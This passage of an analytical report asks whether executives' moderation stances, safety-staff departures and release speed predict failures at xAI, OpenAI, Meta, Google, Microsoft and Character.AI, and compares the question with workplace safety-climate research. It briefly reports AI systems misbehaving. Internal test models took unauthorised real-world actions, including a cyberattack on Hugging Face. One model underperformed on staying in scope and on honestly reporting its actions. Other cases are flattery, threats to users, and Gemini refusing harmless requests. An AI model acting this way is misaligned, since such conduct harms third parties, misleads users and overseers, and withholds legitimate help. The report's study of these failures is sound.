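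Devin Kim's lawsuit, by contrast, alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Jimmy Ba, the xAI cofounder who supervised Kim, flouted Musk's instructions. Kim joined xAI in 2024, worked on the later stages of Grok's training and now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says Ba fired him just before he was due to give a safety presentation to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

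*Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Kim's complaint accuses Ba of putting rapid development ahead of safety. If that is right, pressure for speed from a less famous executive caused much of the harm, and Musk's public statements about free speech would be a poor guide to how xAI made decisions. The anonymous accounts suggest the opposite. Both could be partly true, since an owner can ask for safety testing in general and still object to particular limits. The warnings Kim describes concerned discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, so they are more relevant to the July posts than to the images.

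### When outsiders could have known

Many of these facts came out too late to be useful as warnings. What matters for a forecast is the date when an outsider could have learned of each one:

| Signal | Public from | Major failures still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's statements against moderation | April 2022 | all three |
| Cuts to Twitter's safety staff | late 2022; detailed figures in January 2024 | all three |
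| Marketing of Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" | its launch in 2023 | all three |
| Musk's request for "politically incorrect" facts | June 2025 | July posts, images |
| "Politically incorrect" line in the published prompt | July 4 weekend, 2025 | July posts, images |
| Grok undressing women in public replies | by June 2025 | July posts, images |
| Layoffs of engineers at X | November 2025 | images |
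| Departures of three senior safety staff | early December 2025, if they announced them publicly | images |
| Size of xAI's safety team | February 2026 | none |
| Ignored warnings and changed training rules | February 2026 | none |
| Kim's dismissal in September 2025 | June 2026 | none |

The size of xAI's safety team is probably the most quoted fact about the company's internal safety work, but it became public only after the image scandal, as did the ignored warnings. Nobody outside the company could have used either to predict the failure, though the warnings help to explain it.

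Musk's statements and the Twitter cuts had been public for years before the failures. They did not change before each one, so they could at most suggest that xAI was riskier than other developers, but not when it would fail. The line in the prompt was much more specific. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI's instructions were publicly available. A careful reader could have seen the change over the holiday weekend, which left a few days at most to raise the alarm.

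Grok's earlier images were by far the best warning of the later ones. In June 2025, a post on X connected with requests to undress or edit photographs of real women got more than 27 million views. Anyone who saw Grok complying could have predicted more of the same without knowing who owned the company. A leader's stance is a useful signal only if it adds to what people can learn by trying the product, and it's hard to see what it added in the case of the images.

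Some signals were reassuring. Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to OpenAI, and in May 2025 the company promised stricter reviews and constant monitoring. A forecaster in December 2025 would have had to decide how much weight to give these promises without the hindsight that partly explains why they look empty now.

### Other explanations for Grok's record

Grok's design explains much of the scale. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works", and that putting the tools into X let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed. Design also mattered in July, when Grok copied the tone of extremist threads because it was built to reply in them. A chatbot in a private window would have had no such threads to copy.

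But public replies explain the number of harmful images better than they explain the harm rate. Suppose Grok complied with 90 percent of requests to undress someone in both June and December, and the requests rose from 1,000 a day to 100,000. The harmful images would rise from 900 a day to 90,000, but the rate per request would not change. A measure that divides by exposure would have given xAI a very poor score in June, six months before the scandal. Publicity could also have raised the share of harmful requests, because users saw other people's results and copied them. Even so, those requests produced harmful images only because Grok complied, and it kept complying in the separate app, which has no public replies.

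Commercial pressure is harder to rule out. Musk wanted Grok to catch up with ChatGPT, and average daily downloads of Grok rose 72 percent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. The instructions for the AI companions, which included telling a chatbot to be jealous, were plainly meant to keep users and did nothing for free expression. An executive with no opinion on moderation could have made the same choices to pursue growth, and the insiders' accounts contain evidence of both commercial motives and opposition to moderation.

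Careless engineering could explain the failures in May and July. In May somebody changed the live prompt without permission, and in July an update restored instructions that the company had meant to retire. Both mistakes could happen under a leader who supports moderation. Carelessness explains the images much less well, because xAI had months of warnings and changed its training rules deliberately.

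Press attention probably made all three failures better known than similar ones elsewhere. *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attorneys general accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems, but argued that Grok "merits special attention" because it made such images so easy to produce and spread. The image counts come from samples of Grok's output, so they don't depend on press attention. The New York Times also found that Grok's burst of images was larger than the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. But nobody seems to have sampled a rival chatbot's output in the same way, so the size of the gap between developers is unknown.

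### The case that suggested the hypothesis

Even a perfect account of xAI couldn't confirm the hypothesis, because Grok's failures are the main reason people proposed it. Anyone who starts with a failure and searches the owner's past will find an apparent explanation. Suppose a fifth of technology executives have each of ten independent traits, none related to safety. The chance that the head of the worst-performing company has at least one of them is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent. Opposition to moderation is a more plausible cause than a trait picked at random, but the search would have found an apparent explanation even if views on moderation had no effect.

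The three failures also aren't independent tests of the hypothesis. They share an owner, a company and a social network, so anything unusual about xAI could have caused all three. Grok's future failures could count as evidence if someone writes down a prediction first, but the prediction would also have to cover developers whose records didn't suggest the hypothesis.

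## Staff losses, release speed and failures at other AI developers

Other AI developers with well-known failures provide a fairer check on the hypothesis than xAI, because nobody formed the hypothesis with them in mind. Of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Character.AI, only Meta has a chief executive who has publicly attacked content moderation, so any warning at the others would have come mostly from staff losses and fast releases. Because these companies were chosen for their failures, their cases can show whether there were warning signs, but not how often the same signs appear without a failure following.

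### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI lost safety staff in the year before its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work. In October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, left with a warning that neither OpenAI nor anyone else was ready, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that another safety researcher, Steven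 Adler, had quit.

The most specific warning came on April 11, 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models, according to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

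Thirteen days later, OpenAI began rolling out the flattering update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting only a few days reached many of them.

These reports would have led readers to expect a failure at OpenAI, and one occurred, but the cause OpenAI gave has little to do with short testing. Its release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. Running the same tests for six months would not have closed that gap. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial on its own.

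It is also hard to blame the departures. The people who left worked mainly on the dangers of future systems. Goldman notes that AGI safety research has produced some of the best methods for controlling today's models, so losing those researchers could have indirectly weakened OpenAI's methods. But OpenAI launched the update despite some remaining testers' doubts, and a few more doubters might not have changed that decision.

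In September 2026 OpenAI was releasing models faster still. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) described the pace as "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra released early in the month and two more models, Sol and Luna, soon after. OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which concerned staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anyone who had predicted a public failure of GPT-6.1 Astra from the release schedule would have been wrong, because OpenAI's own tests found the problems before launch.

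Some failures happen before release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that models OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally in 2026 took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The attack had a real victim, but a strict definition of an incident would exclude it because the models weren't deployed, and a measure of release cadence wouldn't capture it.

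### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Meta reorganised its responsible-technology teams twice before the problems with its chatbots. In September 2022 it disbanded a team that considered the downsides of its products, a year after a vice president had praised the team (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI, Reuters reported. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said that Meta was still investing in responsible AI and that the change would help it meet future needs. Moving safety specialists closer to the product could help them catch problems or make them less independent, but a headcount would not show either effect.

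Meta's chatbots had also drawn warnings. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, according to a later letter from Markey. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and took part in sexual role-play. By then Zuckerberg had loosened the rules for users' posts.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules permitted a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The next day, a US senator sent Meta a letter demanding that it preserve its records for an inquiry (Hawley (2025), *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*).

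Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta removed them. That explanation is incomplete. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. A count of ethics staff would have treated the chief ethicist as a safeguard. Meta had also given some thought to limits, since the same rules required the chatbot to refuse requests for naked pictures of Taylor Swift and suggested answering one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

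Outside xAI, the closest thing to direct evidence that a leader's stance on moderation affected a chatbot comes from court papers released in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted to present the chatbots in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship", thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", and wanted to allow adults racier conversations. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy had called it indefensible to let adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18. In March 2024, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

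The same papers also include evidence in Zuckerberg's favour. According to one message, he believed Meta should block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He wrote none of the documents cited. Stone accused New Mexico's attorney general, who had obtained the papers for a lawsuit, of choosing them selectively. A jury later returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in the state's case. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid mental health harms caused by its apps, so it doesn't settle who was responsible for the chatbot rules.

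An outsider could not have used the meeting summary as a warning because it became public two years later. Zuckerberg complained publicly about censorship in January 2025, before the press reports but after Meta had made the decisions behind them in early 2024. Whether his complaints count as a warning depends on whether the analyst dates the failure from the decisions or from the reports. A broader scoring rule would also have included his 2019 speech at Georgetown University defending free expression, which came well before the decisions.

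Meta's own test results would have been a much better signal of failures than the names of the teams it had closed. In those tests, its chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70 percent of the time, according to documents presented in court and described in *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. This rate doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

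### Google's two Gemini failures

Google had also just reorganised a responsible-AI team when Gemini began generating images of racially diverse Nazis. On January 31, 2024, Wired reported that the company was splitting up the group that reviewed new products against its AI principles. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Employees had complained to reporters that Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT.

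Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google senior vice president responsible for Gemini, wrote that the company had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said Gemini had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. An outsider worried about haste might have predicted a botched launch, but would not have found a leader hostile to moderation at Google. The company had instead put too much effort into preventing stereotyped pictures and applied it badly.

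The second failure came in November 2024, while Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about older adults. Gemini called him "a waste of time and resources" and told him to die. Google said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. This single reply, which became an incident because Reddy shared it, is too little evidence to test whether any firm-level signal predicts failures.

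### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

The dates don't support the common claim that Microsoft's elimination of an AI ethics team was a warning that its early chatbot would misbehave. Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group on February 7, 2023. Within about ten days, the chatbot had threatened some users and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Platformer reported the ethics team's history afterwards, in March.

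| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A reorganisation leaves the ethics and society team with about seven people, down from a peak of about 30 | No |
| November 2022 | A user complains on Microsoft's support forum that a test version of the chatbot is rude | Yes |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces 10,000 layoffs across the company | Yes |
| February 2023 | Bing launches and gives hostile replies | Yes |
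| March 6, 2023 | Microsoft tells the rest of the ethics team that it is eliminating their jobs | No |
| March 13, 2023 | Platformer reports both cuts | Yes |

The October reorganisation came before the failure and could have contributed to it, but no outsider knew about the reorganisation. The final cut came after the failure, so it can't have contributed. Microsoft also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's rules.

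Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying that after 15 or more questions the model could become confused or drift into a tone the company had not designed. On February 17, Microsoft limited chats to five questions each. More testing with long chats could have found this fault. The support-forum complaint was a better warning than anything about staffing, as Grok's early images were at xAI, although one complaint among thousands is easy to recognise as a warning only in hindsight.

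### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personalities, would have shown almost none of the usual warning signs. It never had a large safety team to cut. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google after it declined to release their chatbot, and they opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. They didn't campaign against moderation. The service banned sexual content, and many users petitioned Character.AI to loosen its filter.

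In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October, alleging that the company had designed a product that drew children into emotional and sexual relationships. Character.AI disputed the claims and gave no technical cause. It announced new safeguards, including a message directing users to a suicide prevention line, and said it had recently hired a head of trust and safety. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. Garcia and several other families reached settlements with Character.AI and Google in January 2026.

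The founders were publicly impatient with the caution of large companies. Shazeer had said in an interview that such companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. His remark was about speed and risk, so it probably wouldn't affect a score for moderation stance. The service's design was more informative, since it encouraged long, intimate conversations and the service was popular with teenagers.

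### Measuring release cadence

Speed comes up in nearly all of these cases, so a consistent measure of it would be useful. A researcher could use release notes and launch announcements to count the releases in a fixed period and record the gaps between them. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a release, because OpenAI looks much faster if the count includes updates to existing models. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since launch, or about one every ten weeks. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, worked on reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That is fewer than four launches a year across the whole company.

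A count based on announcements also misses some releases, and could have left out the April 2025 update that failed. OpenAI expected that update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and it gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes.

Testing time is harder to find, but developers' system cards, which report a model's risks and test results, sometimes identify the version tested. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists a nearly final version and the launched version. Outside attempts to provoke bad behaviour and two studies of the model's persuasiveness used the nearly final version, and the other tests used the launched one. A former employee told the Financial Times that testing unfinished versions was bad practice, while OpenAI said such versions were nearly identical to the final models. The GPT-4o update is a reason to take the objection seriously,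 since several small changes can together have a large effect.

A card like this shows what the company tested but not for how long. The number of days between a model's completion and its launch would give a rough estimate of testing time if developers published the completion date. For now, outsiders mostly depend on leaks, as with the April 2025 report, and reporters are more likely to get leaks from companies they already watch closely.

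### Why short tests and frequent releases raise risk

Some faults take time to find. According to Windows Central, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into its testing. If testers find a given fault after $\tau$ days on average, and are equally likely to find it on any day, the chance that they miss it in a test lasting $T$ days is

$$P(\text{miss}) = e^{-T/\tau}$$

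With $\tau = 60$, testers would miss the fault about 5 percent of the time in six months and 89 percent of the time in a week. Automation can make up for some of the lost time, as OpenAI argued. If it made testing ten times faster, $\tau$ would fall to 6 and the chance of missing the fault in a week would fall to 31 percent, still about six times the chance with six months of unautomated testing. Automation would have to speed up testing about 26-fold for a week to be as likely to catch the fault as those six months.

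The formula assumes that someone is looking for the fault. When no test covers it, as with flattery in GPT-4o, $\tau$ is effectively infinite and extra days do not help find it.

Frequent releases also give a company more chances to fail. If each release has an independent 5 percent chance of containing a serious fault, a developer with two releases a year has a 10 percent chance of at least one such fault, and a developer with twelve has a 46 percent chance. Rapid releases would therefore predict more failures per year even if every release received the same care, so a study would need to count failures per release as well as per user.

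Release speed may also not predict which company will have the next failure. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. If competition makes all of them speed up together, speed might explain only why the industry as a whole has more failures in some years than in others.

### The case for small, frequent releases

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, and the argument for it is reasonable. The company once withheld GPT-2 because it worried about malicious use. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Real users find faults that testers miss, and a small change is easier to diagnose and reverse than a large one.

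An invented example shows how a developer could have more failures and still do less harm:

| | Two large releases a year | Twelve small releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault in each | 20% | 10% |
| Expected faulty releases a year | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Days until the developer fixes the fault | 60 | 5 |
| Expected days a year with a fault | 24 | 6 |

The developer that releases more often has three times as many faulty releases but a quarter as many days with faults. It would look worse in incident databases but better when judged by its rate of harm, provided that the faults were equally serious.

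GPT-4o fits this example fairly well. OpenAI saw the problem within days and went back to the previous version. It also planned to let volunteers try some later updates first, so that fewer people would be exposed while the company looked for faults. But people noticed the flattery quickly because so many saw it at once. The harm alleged against Character.AI built up over months of private conversation, and five days of monitoring would probably not have revealed it. Some harm is also irreversible, because withdrawing a model that makes sexual images of real people does not remove the images that users have already shared.

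Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, published when he resigned in October 2026, makes the strongest objection from inside OpenAI. He wrote that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If so, small and frequent releases work well for handling a chatbot's personality but poorly for a model that can break into another company's computers, and the same release cadence could predict little harm in one kind of product and a lot in another.

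### What resignations reveal

Public resignations are visible to outsiders and come from people with inside knowledge, but their number is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many safety-minded people a company employs and how likely each is to resign publicly. A company with 100 such people, each with a 5 percent chance of resigning publicly in a given year, averages five public resignations a year. A company with three such people, each with a 33 percent chance, averages about one. The first company gets most of the bad press, although its staff are much less likely to leave in protest.

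According to Goldman, OpenAI had employed a large number of AGI safety researchers since its founding, so it could lose more of them than xAI's small team ever contained. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 47 percent of the group left within months. That rate is more useful than a list of names, but it needs to be compared with turnover in the rest of the company. Kokotajlo also couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. John Schulman, one of the people on his list, went to work at Anthropic, so departures from one developer can benefit another.

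The stated reasons for leaving vary widely. Tech Brew (2026) reported at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes Zoë Hitzig leaving OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, concerns that bear directly on a deployed product. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter about several interconnected crises, including AI. Counting each departure simply as a safety resignation would hide these differences.

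Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how hard these departures are to interpret. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake. He also believed that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, though he believed it was trying its best.

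According to Nolan, Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes of this kind, so Coxon's departure could mean that something had got worse. But Hubinger's reply suggests that Coxon's main worry was already common inside the company, and Hubinger stayed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of several leading developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Because such concern is widespread in the industry, it is of very little use in predicting which company's chatbot will produce hateful text or sexual images next year.

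Robinson's complaint was closer to everyday deployment. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, and he wanted AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of live models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) notes that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in testing. His resignation was therefore partly a response to a failure that had already happened, so it should not be counted as a warning of that failure, though it could still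 be a warning of later ones.

A lack of public criticism is even harder to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company, and it dropped the threat only after reporters exposed it. Some of the rise in public criticism since then may be because people are freer to speak. Companies also lose safety staff for reasons other than protest. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. A headcount would not show whether they had leaked secrets, raised awkward concerns or both.

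## Predicting accidents from leadership and culture in other industries

Researchers who study factories, chemical plants and medical device makers have much better data on leaders and accidents than anyone has for AI. Some studies cover thousands of workplaces over several years and count injuries that employers must record by law. This evidence is statistical, unlike the individual AI cases, but it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

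### Two views of what leaders can do

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory of normal accidents in a book that drew heavily on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In this theory, a system is prone to such accidents when it has both interactive complexity, meaning that its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Small faults in such a system eventually combine into a large accident, and extra safeguards can make things worse by adding more parts that interact.

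Other researchers studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that rarely have accidents even though their work is dangerous. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described the habits these high-reliability organisations share. Staff treat small errors as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely and prepare to recover from failures. When something goes wrong, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank.

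If Weick and Sutcliffe are right, leaders matter a lot because they decide whether an employee who reports an error is thanked or punished. If Perrow is right, a leader's attitude matters less once a complex system is running, and the most important decision is whether to build it. The two views still overlap, since Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, accepted that regulation, design, training and mindfulness can always prevent more serious accidents, but he argued that some complex systems "cannot be made safe" whatever people do.

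Each theory fits some AI failures. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update looks like a normal accident, since each change seemed beneficial on its own and the combination caused the trouble. Grok's sexualised images look more like a failure of the habits that Weick and Sutcliffe describe, because safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers. A leader's attitude should predict failures like Grok's better than failures like GPT-4o's.

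### What employees think of their managers

Most statistical work on culture concerns safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much priority their organisation gives to safety. Researchers survey employees about, for example, whether managers stay strict about safety when work falls behind schedule, and compare the answers with injury records. Climate is a leading indicator if it changes before injury rates do and a lagging one if it changes afterwards.

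Many studies compared a survey with injuries from before the survey, which can't show that climate predicts anything. Beus, Payne and colleagues, in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two directions when they pooled earlier research in 2010. A negative correlation in their results means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries:

| Relationship in groups of workers | Correlation |
|---|---|
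| Earlier injuries and later safety climate | −0.29 |
| Earlier safety climate and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Earlier injuries and later perceived management commitment | −0.22 |
| Earlier perceived management commitment and later injuries | −0.30 |

Injuries predicted the overall climate slightly better than the climate predicted injuries, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap. A 2006 review by Clarke found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.33 when climate came first and −0.22 when injuries came first. Some of the disagreement may arise because Clarke combined studies of individual workers' perceptions with studies of whole groups. Beus and colleagues found that earlier injuries had a weaker relation with individual perceptions (−0.16) than with group ones. Either way, people seem to revise their opinion of a company's safety after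 someone gets hurt, so employees' opinions after a scandal are poor evidence of what the company was like before it.

The result for management commitment is the most encouraging one for the hypothesis about leaders. Workers' beliefs about their managers' priorities were the most robust predictor of later injuries, and the only part of safety climate for which the estimated range across workplaces (−0.41 to −0.18) excluded zero.

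A correlation of −0.30 between management commitment and injury rates is too weak to identify individual dangerous workplaces reliably. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of workplaces with below-average commitment have above-average injury rates, compared with about 40 percent of workplaces with above-average commitment. If below-average commitment were treated as a warning, about 40 percent of the warnings would be false alarms, and about 40 percent of the workplaces with above-average injury rates would get no warning.

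Some surveys also make climate look more informative than it is, because they ask how risky the job itself is. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.47 between earlier injuries and the answers to those questions, though from only three studies. Those answers can reflect the work rather than the climate, since firefighting is dangerous even under an excellent fire chief. A score for an AI executive's moderation stance could have the same flaw if the scorer already knew how permissive the company's chatbot was.

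Some newer studies still have the timing problem. For example, *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) measured safety climate and injuries in a single cross-sectional survey in Korea.

### How quickly a warning goes out of date

Even a good safety climate survey may be useful for only a few months. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) linked 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites of a multinational chemical company to more than 14,000 incident records. The survey was done in 2007, and the records covered the two years on either side.

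Bergman and colleagues calculated how much of the difference in incident rates between sites the survey could explain, after allowing for things like region and how hazardous each site's chemical process was. They did this for the first month after the survey, then the first two months, and so on up to two years. Minor incidents needed only first aid or caused less than $10,000 of damage. More serious ones included broken bones, or damage of up to $150,000.

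| Period after the survey | More serious incidents | Minor incidents | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| First 2 months | 4.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| First 3 months | 5.3% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| First 4 months | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| First 12 months | 0.4% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| First 24 months | 0.9% | 5.4% | 0.2% |

Bergman and colleagues concluded that a survey stops predicting the more serious incidents after three months, and they recommended repeating it at least every quarter. A researcher who had only yearly totals would have concluded that climate was unrelated to serious incidents. A single survey remained informative about minor incidents for two years. The survey never predicted near misses, which is odd because near misses presumably have much the same causes as accidents. Deaths, permanent disabilities and damage above $150,000 were too rare to analyse.

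The three-month limit is not very precise. With only 42 sites, Bergman and colleagues judged their results by size rather than statistical significance, and a few serious incidents in the first month could have changed the pattern. Still, the limit is a reason to doubt that one measurement of a company's culture can forecast its worst failures years later.

A site's incident record predicted its later incidents far better than its safety climate did. Incident rates in the year before the survey and the year after it had a correlation of 0.71 for more serious incidents and 0.90 for minor ones. Safety climate had a correlation of 0.08 with the next year's rate of more serious incidents, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction, and −0.21 with the rate of minor ones. These correlations don't adjust for differences between sites, so a site's record partly reflects how dangerous its work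 always was, but that doesn't matter for forecasting. Similarly, Grok's earlier images gave the best warning of its later ones.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) looked at individual survey questions. Its data also came from a 2007 survey with 8,198 responses, apparently the same one, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence. The best predictor was whether employees thought their site did a good job of routine housekeeping. It had a correlation of −0.42 with the next year's more serious environmental incidents, such as spills. The correlation was only −0.04 for whether site management focused on process safety in audits and inspections.

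Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations between survey questions and environmental incidents, and seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about five. But four of the seven involved housekeeping, and another two involved whether the site corrected safety problems promptly, so the pattern is probably not all luck. Both questions concern things employees can see for themselves. Outsiders can make a similar observation about an AI developer by checking how long it takes to fix faults that users report.

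### Executives' pay and politics

Outsiders can look up how a public company pays its chief executive, though they usually can't survey its employees. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, examined stock options, which let an executive buy shares later at a fixed price. The executive gains if the share price rises but loses nothing if it falls, which encourages risk-taking.

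Gilroy (2015), in an article for the University of Notre Dame, describes a study of 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. The researchers measured the share of each executive's pay that came from options over two years, then looked for product recalls in the following year. Recalls were more likely when the share was larger. Pay was measured before the recalls, so an outsider could in principle have used it as a warning. The relation was strongest for chief executives who were new to the job and nearly absent among founders. Musk and Zuckerberg are both founders, so this signal might be of little use for either of them.

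Executives' politics are closer to a moderation stance because both concern what a leader believes. *The Politics of Product Safety* (2025) used top managers' political donations to place the leadership of 88 medical product companies on a scale from liberal to conservative. These companies had 4,072 serious recalls from 2002 to 2015. Companies whose leadership was one standard deviation more liberal than average (a moderately large difference) issued 1.10 fewer recalls a year but took 22 days longer to start them. If every company was in the data for all 14 years, the average was about 3.3 recalls per company a year, so 1.10 fewer is about a third.

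*The Politics of Product Safety* found that companies with more liberal teams also had fewer adverse events related to product quality, which partly explained their lower number of recalls. This is some evidence that their recalls were not fewer and slower simply because they were more reluctant to recall products. Companies whose teams had mixed politics had fewer recalls and made them faster. *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* found that injuries increased when activist investors targeted a company, and increased more if its board was not liberal.

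These results suggest that an executive's publicly recorded attitudes can be related to the quality of a company's products, and that the relation can be fairly large. They are not a finding about content moderation, however. The proposed explanation is that liberal leaders put more weight on customer safety and conservative ones on financial returns, which has nothing to do with speech. Someone can also support free expression for either liberal or conservative reasons.

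Lobbying is another political signal that outsiders can see. Giannetti and Srinivasan (2022), in *Corporate lobbying and product recalls*, argue that lobbying makes medical device makers put less emphasis on product safety, which leads to more recalls. Like the research on donations, this assumes that recalls are a fair measure of product safety.

### Why careful companies may recall more

A recall requires a defect and, in many cases, a decision by the company to act on it. *Hiding operational problems that need to be revealed* studied 120 companies that had 4,355 recalls and 153 environmental accidents between 2002 and 2013. After an environmental accident, a company was on average 32 percent less likely to recall a product. The proposed reason is that managers avoided recalls because their company already looked incompetent and a recall would make it look worse. If that is right, a company's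 recall count can fall when the company is in trouble.

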